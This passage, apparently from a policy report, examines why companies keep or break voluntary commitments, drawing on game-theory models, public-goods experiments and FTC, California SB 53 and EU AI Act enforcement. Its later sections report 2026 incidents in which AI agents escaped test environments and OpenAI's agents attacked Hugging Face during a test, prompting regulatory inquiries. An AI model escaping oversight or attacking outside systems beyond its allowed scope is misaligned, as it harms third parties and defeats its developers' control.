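| Firm A does nothing | A earns 100, B earns 84 | Both pay the tax and earn 64 |

If B does nothing, A earns 84 by making the whole cut and 64 by paying the tax, so A makes the cut. B can therefore do nothing and earn 100. The industry meets its target, but splitting the cut evenly would be cheaper because each further cut costs more than the last. If the regulator asks for 12 units instead of 16, a firm that cuts alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, and both firms doing nothing becomes another stable outcome.

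The reassuring result depends on a threat that no firm doubts and on each firm knowing that its own effort will decide the outcome. With 400 members in the Consumer Goods Forum, a company could hardly have known this about its own effort on deforestation. Dawson and Segerson themselves cite a European Environment Agency survey that found considerable free riding by smaller firms when a trade association acts for its industry.

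Governments cannot always make a believable threat to regulate. Stahn points out in *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation* that a threatened rule still has to get through the legislature. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that a government may offer companies a weak voluntary scheme because political opposition has made a tax impossible. The realistic alternative to such a scheme is no policy, so comparing its results with those of a strict law would be unfair.

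### Signing to forestall a law

Companies may act before anyone proposes a law, so that campaigners decide fighting for one is not worth the trouble. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed this theory and tested it on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. Membership is an indirect measure, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and neighbours who put pressure on firms directly.

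In a later model, *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) found that companies may do less, rather than more, as a law becomes more likely. An industry first decides how far to cut pollution voluntarily. A campaign group then decides whether to pay for a political fight, and if it does, a bill passes with some probability. The group stays out if the bill would add too little to the voluntary cut.

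Suppose the fight would cost the group a tenth of what it would gain from the law, and half the legal cut would cost the industry a quarter as much as the full one. If complying with the law costs the industry 100, the model gives these results:

| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary cut that keeps campaigners out, as a share of the legal cut | Cost of the voluntary cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
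|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Cut voluntarily |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Cut voluntarily |

If the bill has a 15% chance of passing, a modest voluntary step is enough to persuade campaigners not to fight for it. At 90%, the industry will almost certainly have to make the cut anyway, and acting first lets it do slightly less. At probabilities in between, satisfying the campaigners costs the industry more than risking the bill. An industry that is unsure how determined the campaigners are may also do more than it needs to. Lyon and Maxwell think such effects may explain why American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in 2004, when the government had rejected mandatory limits. For example, 28 large companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange had committed to a 4% cut by 2006.

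This model fits promises less well than it fits investments, because Lyon and Maxwell assume that the industry cannot reverse its voluntary cut. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it. But a promise due in four years costs nothing on the day of signing, and if it persuades lawmakers not to regulate, the company loses its reason to deliver. The chocolate industry, for instance, signed its protocol almost four years before its hardest promise was due. Pre-emption is therefore a better explanation of why companies sign than of why they deliver.

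### Poor performers looking for cover

Customers and neighbours often cannot tell a clean plant from a dirty one, so a scheme's badge is valuable, and it may be most valuable to companies with something to hide. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a clean firm, which would spend 2 to meet the scheme's code, and 8 to a dirty firm, which would spend 12. If the scheme expels firms that ignore the code, the clean firm gains 3 by joining, and the dirty firm stays out because it would lose 4. If the scheme never expels anyone, the dirty firm can join, ignore the code and gain 8.

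Economists call this adverse selection. The clean firm can now also ignore the code and save its 2, a related problem called moral hazard. Once outsiders realise the badge means little, it loses its value for everyone. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems, drawing partly on a comparison of four trade associations' programmes that Lenox and Jennifer Nash published in 2003.

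Trade associations have reasons to avoid expelling members that break their promises. In a volume from the US National Academies, Jennifer Nash notes that firms can benefit from much of what an association achieves, such as favourable laws, without joining. An association that polices its members therefore risks driving them away. In her account, associations have taken that risk only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Responsible Care is the standard example, and its members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same industry.

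Rewards for participants could make expulsion a stronger penalty. Innes and Sam describe Performance Track, a later Environmental Protection Agency programme that offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. But unless the agency checks which firms deserve such rewards, they will attract dirty firms too.

### Easy promises and high compliance

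In the 1990s several scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their treaties, even though nobody punishes them for breaking one. They concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or changes beyond a state's control. They recommended clearer rules, practical help and more openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but disputed the conclusion about why breaches happen.

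In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they avoided promising anything difficult.

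Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart substantially from what they would have done without it. Depth is in effect the additionality a promise would have if everyone kept it. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Each gains from the agreement but would gain more by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country abandons the agreement for a time. With *d* at 0.95, two periods of punishment can support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19%.

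Their historical examples support the same conclusion. Most cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade agreements deepened in the 1990s, governments also made it harder to block penalties. For more than two decades, oil tankers discharged at least three times as much oil as an international convention allowed. A new convention in 1978 required tankers to carry special ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for a tank much more easily than for a discharge at sea, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

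Downs and colleagues concede that they could not directly measure how tempted states were to cheat, so they could not prove that weak enforcement kept treaties shallow. They also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute procedures and penalties combined. A voluntary scheme may therefore do well without penalties in an industry where the cleaner process is getting cheaper every year, although the scheme will deserve little of the credit.

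### Promises that depend on rivals

Downs and colleagues' tariff agreement works only because each country's promise depends on the other's conduct. The same reasoning applies to a race in which two developers each decide every year whether to run lengthy safety tests. Suppose each earns 10 if both run the tests and 5 if neither does. If only one skips them, it earns 14 and the other earns 2.

A conditional promise to test can produce more safety than an unconditional one. A developer that promises to test no matter what its rival does gives the rival no reason to be careful, because the rival can earn 14 every year. If the developer promises to test for as long as its rival does, the rival can earn 14 only until the developer notices, and 5 a year after that. Skipping the tests gains the rival 4 once and loses it 5 in every later year. With *d* at 0.9, those losses come to 45, so the rival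 does better to keep testing if the chance of being noticed is above about 9%.

A voluntary commitment to safety testing works only if each company can see what the other is doing and both have agreed to test. Without confidence that others would comply, according to Downs and colleagues, states in fishing agreements saw little reason to make their fishermen obey international limits. Detecting a breach also doesn't help if nobody responds. Japan secretly broke the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, and the United States missed most of the violations, while domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

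A condition on a promise becomes an escape clause when a company can invoke it even though no rival has broken a promise, and decides for itself whether the condition holds. A company with eight rivals needs only one careless rival to be excused. If all nine have the same clause and each suspects the others, they can all skip the promised tests without breaking their word.

Escape clauses can still be useful, provided that using them carries some penalty. Downs and colleagues argue that trade negotiators choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let a government cheat when pressure at home is exceptional. Without that freedom, governments might agree only to smaller cuts in trade barriers. The weakened pause pledges at the leading AI companies are mostly closer to escape clauses than to reciprocal agreements, because each company judges its rivals itself.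 Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them can make a strong case for safety comes closest to reciprocity.

### The theories against the records

Each theory accounts for some of the records and has trouble with others.

| Theory | Prediction | Record that fits | Record that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Companies keep promises if a breach would be visible and costly for years | Nuclear operators faced the same inspectors' questions at every visit | Most companies reported meeting their 2020 emissions targets, though hardly anyone noticed failures |
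| Regulatory threat | Companies deliver more as a law becomes likelier | English makers of milk drinks cut sugar by more than yogurt makers did | AI companies showed that they had satisfied only about half of the White House items, though regulation seemed to be coming |
| Pre-emption | Companies sign when a law looms and lose interest once the danger passes | The chocolate industry signed quickly and then missed its deadlines | Software companies went on signing CISA's pledge after the officials behind it had resigned |
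| Adverse selection | Poor performers join schemes that expel nobody | Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms | Companies with 2020 emissions targets had better environmental records than others |
| Depth | Companies keep easy promises and break hard ones | Cocoa companies delivered statements and a foundation but no certification | More ambitious emissions targets were no likelier to fail |
| Conditional promises | Companies relax if they think rivals are careless | AI companies weakened their pause pledges | Clothing brands stayed bound by the Accord, though Walmart and Gap had not signed it |

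Some of the mismatches are less serious than they look. The emissions targets were individual goals, with no shared label that weak performers could use to look better, so there was little scope for adverse selection. The clothing brands had signed a contract and could not simply leave. The AI companies' modest score under regulatory threat is consistent with Lyon and Maxwell's middle range, where doing little has the lower expected cost, but it is also consistent with companies doing the work and publishing nothing.

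The larger difficulty is that nobody measured the gain from a breach, the loss from exposure or the companies' patience in any of these schemes, so one can always choose values afterward that fit the outcome. Cases where one part of the arrangement changed while the rest stayed much the same are more informative.

Responsible Care's auditors made poor conduct more likely to be seen, but emissions and accidents did not discernibly improve. This counts against the idea that checking alone improves conduct. It also fits the depth argument, since the scheme had set no pollution target.

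In the car makers' agreement, by contrast, information was good throughout and fines were added later. The companies missed the voluntary target but met a stricter legal one early, so inability to cut emissions looks like a weak explanation here, although the fines were not the only thing that had changed.

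## Laboratory experiments on pledges, review and deadlines

We can't observe how much the chemical industry would have polluted in the 1990s without Responsible Care. In a laboratory, though, an experimenter can randomly assign some groups of volunteers to a pledge scheme and others to none, then compare what they do. Random assignment prevents keen players from choosing the scheme themselves and making it look more effective than it is. The drawback is that the volunteers are mostly students playing for small sums.

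### The public-goods game

Most of these experiments are versions of the public-goods game. Suppose four players get €10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally, so every euro a player puts in returns 50 cents to each of the four. If all four give everything, each ends up with €20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps €10. A player who holds back while the other three give everything ends up with €25, and the others get €15 each.

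A player earns 50 cents more for each euro they keep, whatever the others do, so purely selfish players would give nothing. In experiments, players who meet only once typically give about half their money. An industry's reputation for safety is a little like the pot, because each company pays for its own precautions but all of them share the benefit.

### Talk, fines and both

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used a similar game in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, but players took from a shared resource instead of giving to a pot. Some groups could talk and make agreements but not enforce them, some could fine one another but not talk, and others talked once and could then impose fines. Ostrom (1998) summarises the results of this line of experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

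In each round, players divided their tokens between a safe investment and the shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. Some players had 10 tokens a round and others had 25. The larger allotment let players do more damage and made cheating more tempting.

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum return | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but play | 10 | 37% | |
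| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Nothing but play | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39%, but no gain after the cost of fining | |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | |
| Agree on their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Decline to agree on fines | 25 | 56% | 42% |

The 10-token groups nearly reached the maximum, and players took more than they had agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions, although standard game theory treats talk as irrelevant when nothing enforces it. Players chose in private and learned only the group's total, so they could not tell who had cheated. They scolded the unknown cheat anyway, and a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make that player keep to the agreement again.

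Fines did little good without communication between players. Players were willing to pay to fine others, but the fees and fines used up what the group gained, and a few people who had been fined took revenge on whoever they suspected of fining them.

The 93% is weaker evidence for letting a group write its own penalties than it looks, because the groups chose whether to have fines and only four of the six did. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with. Researchers face the same problem when they compare companies inside and outside a scheme. The players had also taken part in earlier rounds of the research, so they already knew the game.

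The finding about talk has held up better than the finding about fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment in which non-binding agreements raised the yield but fines did not, whether or not players could also talk. Experiments in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens had a similar result, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release on research Ostrom helped conduct.

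### Pledge and review

In company schemes, each company often announces what it will do and outsiders comment, while the decision-makers rarely meet before each decision. The 2015 Paris climate agreement uses a similar process of announcement and comment for countries, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, designed a game to resemble it.

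The experiment placed 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of five. Each player had 20 poker chips, five worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1. Each chip a player gave up paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe was certain and cost each member €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, to zero at 100. A €1 chip given beyond the first 50 was therefore worth 45 cents to the player who gave it (5 cents plus 2% of €20) and €2.25 to the group as a whole.

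Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player pledged a number of chips, then gave chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everybody saw all the figures after each stage. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

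The clearest effect of review was higher targets. Players without review proposed a target of about 79 chips on average, and those who expected grades after the pledges or at the end proposed about 13 more. Pledges were also somewhat higher in all three versions with review, mostly because they followed the targets. A target ten chips higher went with about two more chips pledged per player.

Actual contributions rose much less reliably. Review after the pledges or midway made no discernible difference. With review at the end, contributions were 19% higher, which cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. That would be an important effect if it were real, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in nine even if review did nothing. Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. In every version, pledges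 fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges.

The grades depended on when players gave them. Right after the pledges, players had only promises to judge, and someone who pledged three more chips got a mark about one grade better. By the end, players could see what everyone had given, and among people who had given the same amount, they gave worse grades to those who had promised more. Groups that score AI companies on their published safety frameworks mostly have only promises to judge, as the players did at the start. At the end, players gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, where lower is better, but received 3.6 from others, which is a reason to be careful with any company's account of its own progress.

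Low pledges predicted contributions better than high ones. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes hardly anything. Free riders reduced the total by more than their own missing chips, because more cooperative players reacted by giving less in the second stage. The 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips had one free rider among them, while the six worst groups averaged between one and two each. The AI companies that made their pause pledges depend on what rivals do were reacting to a similar worry, although players in the game could see exactly who had held back.

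### Promises that players kept without effect

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, gave players more ways to make pledges effective. Their 371 participants, recruited at the National University of Singapore, played online in groups of three for 18 rounds. Each chose how much to produce, up to 40 units, and earned money on every unit unless a disaster wiped out the round's income. The chance of disaster rose with the square of the group's total production. It was 36% at 60 units and 64% at 80. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, but purely selfish players would produce 25.8 each.

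After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make agreements. Players proposed their own limits for the next three rounds, the group voted on them, and each player then decided whether to join. In this version, 85% of players joined, and members stayed within their limits about 90% of the time. But average production was 23.6 units, compared with 23.5 in groups without pledges.

The players had promised very little. The average pledge was 25.4 units, more than the average player produced, and only a third of pledges were below what that player had been producing at the start. Players kept about 90% of their pledges, but the pledges did not lower production. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties predicts this combination, and the experiment shows it more clearly than their historical cases could, because the researchers knew what players did without an agreement.

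In another version, players who broke a pledge paid a fine for each unit above it, but this didn't help limit production. Players who joined the agreement kept their pledges about 98% of the time, but production was 24.0 units, because players could pledge high limits or stay out of the agreement. Del Ponte and colleagues had set the fine high enough to produce the best outcome for the group if everyone joined with an ambitious pledge. They also tried a ranking in which players awarded one another reputation points and the winner had a tree planted in their name. The ranking had no discernible effect on production, alone or with fines.

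Del Ponte and colleagues also review earlier experiments, most of which found that announcing an intention or signing a non-binding agreement does not raise average contributions. Some evidence suggests that free conversation does. This may explain why Ostrom's players, who could explain the problem to one another, bargain and complain, did well, while Barrett and Dannenberg's, who exchanged numbers and grades, did not. The review also reports that disapproval from other players tends to raise contributions only briefly, and that fines work when they are high enough to make cheating unprofitable and nobody can opt out.

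In some other laboratory experiments, however, pledge and review has made groups more efficient, apparently because cooperative players could use pledges to learn, without risk, how cooperative their partners were.

### Why people finish late

Players in these games miss a pledge because they would rather keep the money. Companies also miss dates they meant to meet. One reason is the planning fallacy, in which people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late.

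Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada when they would hand in their final-year thesis. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Only 30% of students finished by the date they had called most likely, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did take longer.

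People seem to make this mistake because they picture how the work will go and ignore how long such work has taken them before. They blame earlier delays on bad luck that will not recur. When Buehler and colleagues had students connect their forecasts with their own past experience, the forecasts were no longer too optimistic. Observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish. If companies behave like these students, an outsider who knows how late an industry's earlier projects ran would judge a proposed milestone better than the people who will do the work.

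*Backward planning*, a later paper on how to make such forecasts more realistic, lists many studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks. The cause is less settled. There is some evidence that the optimism fades when people forecast anonymously, which would mean that they partly want to impress whoever is asking. Buehler and colleagues also note that sponsors of large public projects may deliberately understate time and cost to win approval. Either motive would be stronger for a chief executive announcing a milestone beside a senator than for a student giving a forecast by telephone.

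In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than they expected, but Buehler and colleagues observe that people usually meet important deadlines, if only just. Most students hand in assignments on time because a teacher is waiting for them. A company's milestone can be a deadline of this kind, but it is closer to a forecast if nobody outside the company will ask for the work on that date.

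Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, tested whether people can help themselves by setting their own deadlines. One class of executives on a university course chose binding dates for three papers, and another was given evenly spaced ones. Many in the first class chose dates before the end of the course, evidently because they expected to procrastinate, although they would lose marks for missing those dates and gained nothing directly by being early. But the class spaced its dates less well than the teacher did, and got lower grades. In a second experiment, volunteers proofreading three texts found the most errors with evenly spaced deadlines, fewer with deadlines they had chosen, and the fewest with a single deadline at the end.

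Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, also found that students wanted to set deadlines for themselves, but the deadlines did not appear to raise the share of tasks they completed. Ariely and Wertenbroch's participants lost marks or money for lateness, so their experiments provide little evidence about deadlines that a company can miss without penalty.

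### From students to companies

Some features that make these games easy to interpret also make them unlike an industry scheme. Everyone in Barrett and Dannenberg's game saw what everyone else had given, so nobody could hide their contribution, whereas almost a third of the companies with 2020 emissions targets stopped reporting on them. Pledges in the game were also numbers, so nobody could argue later about what they meant, as companies can with a vaguely worded promise.

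A player in these experiments makes a pledge and keeps or breaks it within the hour, whereas in a company one executive may announce a promise and another may have to find the money for it years later, perhaps after the first has left. The planning fallacy is probably the laboratory finding that applies best to companies, because applying it requires no assumption about what they want. But a company has project managers and records that a student lacks, and it may or may not use them to correct its forecasts.

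The games also leave out competition between AI companies, which probably tempts them to break promises more than the few euros an experimenter can offer tempt players. But players don't answer to customers, employees or regulators, so the experiments may underestimate how much a public promise constrains a company.

Where the experiments can be compared with industry records, the two agree on much. Outside audits had no discernible effect on the chemical industry's emissions, and reputation points had none on production in the Singapore experiments. The nuclear operators may be an exception, but their executives heard one another's grades face to face, which is closer to Ostrom's players scolding one another than to a published scorecard. The experiments with fines also fit the car makers' history. Players in Singapore escaped the fines by promising little or not joining, which the car makers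 could not do once the European Union had set their targets by law.

In the Magdeburg game, the pledges that players broke were the high ones, but among companies with 2020 emissions targets, the more ambitious were no more likely to fail. Companies may have set high targets only when they already had a plan for reaching them, whereas students chose theirs within minutes. The companies' self-reported results may also hide the difference, since least is known about the targets that disappeared.

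## How law reaches promises that are formally voluntary

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a promise that carries no penalty of its own. Brands in the Bangladesh Accord signed a contract with unions, but no contract obliges AI companies to keep their White House or Seoul promises. A regulator can instead argue that a broken promise misled customers, and lawmakers can require companies to follow their own written policies.

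### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business since 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC has to show that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that the point was "material", meaning likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

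The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this power against broken privacy promises for more than two decades. In 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly sent users of a Prozac reminder service an email that showed all 669 of their addresses. Lilly had promised to protect their privacy, so the FTC treated the accident as evidence that the promise was false, and the company settled. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had let apps see information users had marked as private. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking the terms of that settlement.

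A company can also mislead people by claiming to belong to a voluntary scheme. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, after the FTC alleged, among other things, that it had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code that required it to disclose such tracking. The agency also brought dozens of cases over Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' data, but most were against companies that still claimed to be members after their membership had lapsed, which is much easier to prove than that a member has done too little.

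A safety promise is harder to enforce this way than a privacy promise. A parent choosing a chatbot may well care whether its maker has tested it for harm to children. But few people choose one because the developer told the White House it would have a programme to catch disloyal staff, so the FTC might struggle to show that this promise was material.

Vague wording protects companies too, because a claim has to be definite enough to be false. But the FTC considers the overall impression a company gives, so a cautious phrase deep in a policy may not offset a confident press release. Statements about what a company already does are easier to disprove than statements about what it will do. A progress report may therefore carry more legal risk than the pledge it describes, which gives signatories another reason to report little.

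A company can usually change a promise lawfully if the change applies only to the future. In 2004 the FTC objected when Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data customers had already given it. An AI company's pause pledge has no similar group of customers who could be harmed by a change, so a company that openly weakens its pledge probably faces little risk from this part of the law.

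The FTC is also slow to impose penalties. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and then fine the company if it breaks the order, as it did with Facebook.

### The FTC's inquiry and the state lawsuits

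On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, a senior FTC official confirmed to ABC News that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, cites a report that the inquiry had been under way for months. The inquiry grew out of the incidents in which AI agents reached outside their test environments, not out of any company's failure to keep a White House or Seoul promise.

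On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency can therefore compare the companies' public statements with their internal records, which the researchers who scored AI companies from published documents could not do.

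According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and its inquiry also includes METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change its models' design. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

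Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. On 16 November California sued over the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and then missed signs that its agents had escaped. That assurance described OpenAI's existing practice, which makes it easier to challenge in court than a promise about the future.

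California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. Under the first, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, and a court can impose up to $2,500 per violation. Courts may count thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

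### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that it requires AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies promised much the same at Seoul in 2024, but California can now take them to court if they fail to comply.

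As enacted, the law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. It prohibits misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The report treats how much detail frameworks should contain as an open question for California. The answer will largely determine how much the law can do, because a company can hardly break a framework that commits it to very little.

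The first dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, and five days later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by leaving out safeguards that its own framework required for a model with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods.

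According to Fortune (2026), the safety report that OpenAI released with the model already contained this reading. OpenAI therefore disclosed it before anyone accused the company, but not before it had to decide whether to add the safeguards. *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, an unsigned Controlplane Labs blog post, claims instead that OpenAI clarified this only after a watchdog noticed.

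To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong. California's November complaint instead centres on the Hugging Face attack, and its title page cites the two older laws rather than SB 53. This may be because SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

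OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to extend the law in August 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

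New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar framework in Senate Bill 315. According to Ziosi, SB 53 had inspired both states by November 2026.

Some of these laws may not last. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court.

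### What signing the EU code changes

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that sets out how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs.

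A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter's commitments include writing a safety framework, carrying it out and giving it to the EU's AI Office. The companies took on much the same tasks at Seoul, but a regulator can now ask to see the work.

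Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If a company under scrutiny offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

| Law | What a company can be liable for | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
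|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Misleading customers about something that matters to them | FTC | Usually none for a first deception; fines for breaking a later order |
| California's unfair competition law | Misleading the public, or breaking another law | Attorney general and local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow its own framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
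| RAISE Act | Failing to report as required, or making false statements | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties | European Commission | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million |

The Commission has not yet used its new power against an AI developer. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks, and they replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

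The outcome is hard to predict. The Act exempts some research before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the attacks (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Hugging Face attack also happened about three weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine, which may give OpenAI another defence.

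### Fuller frameworks and weaker pledges

The best evidence that legal deadlines influenced companies comes from the July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta did so without having signed the EU code, so the legal duties and deadlines may have mattered more than signing it.

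But all five companies are subject to these laws, so there is no comparable group without a deadline. Their models also became much more dangerous over the same period, which gave them another reason to expand their frameworks. The law seems to have had less effect on companies that didn't already have a framework. Mistral, for example, may have met the EU code's requirement by giving the AI Office an unpublished framework.

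Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened their pause pledges, which fits the argument that legal liability makes companies promise less. A company that can be sued for breaking its own framework has a reason to write "may" instead of "will", just as the players in Singapore avoided fines by pledging little.

The dates only partly support this explanation. Google added its condition about competitors in February 2025 and OpenAI in April, months before California passed SB 53 in September. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition as the reason. Legal concerns may still have influenced all three companies, because the EU had already passed its law when they acted, and none of them would be likely to publish its lawyers' advice.

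The size of California's penalty is a better reason for doubt. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. A fine that small would hardly persuade the company to delay a valuable model, but it is also unlikely to have deterred the company from promising to delay one. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, enough to influence both decisions. Lawsuits by states or shareholders could also cost far more than $1 million, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the year it rewrote its pledge.

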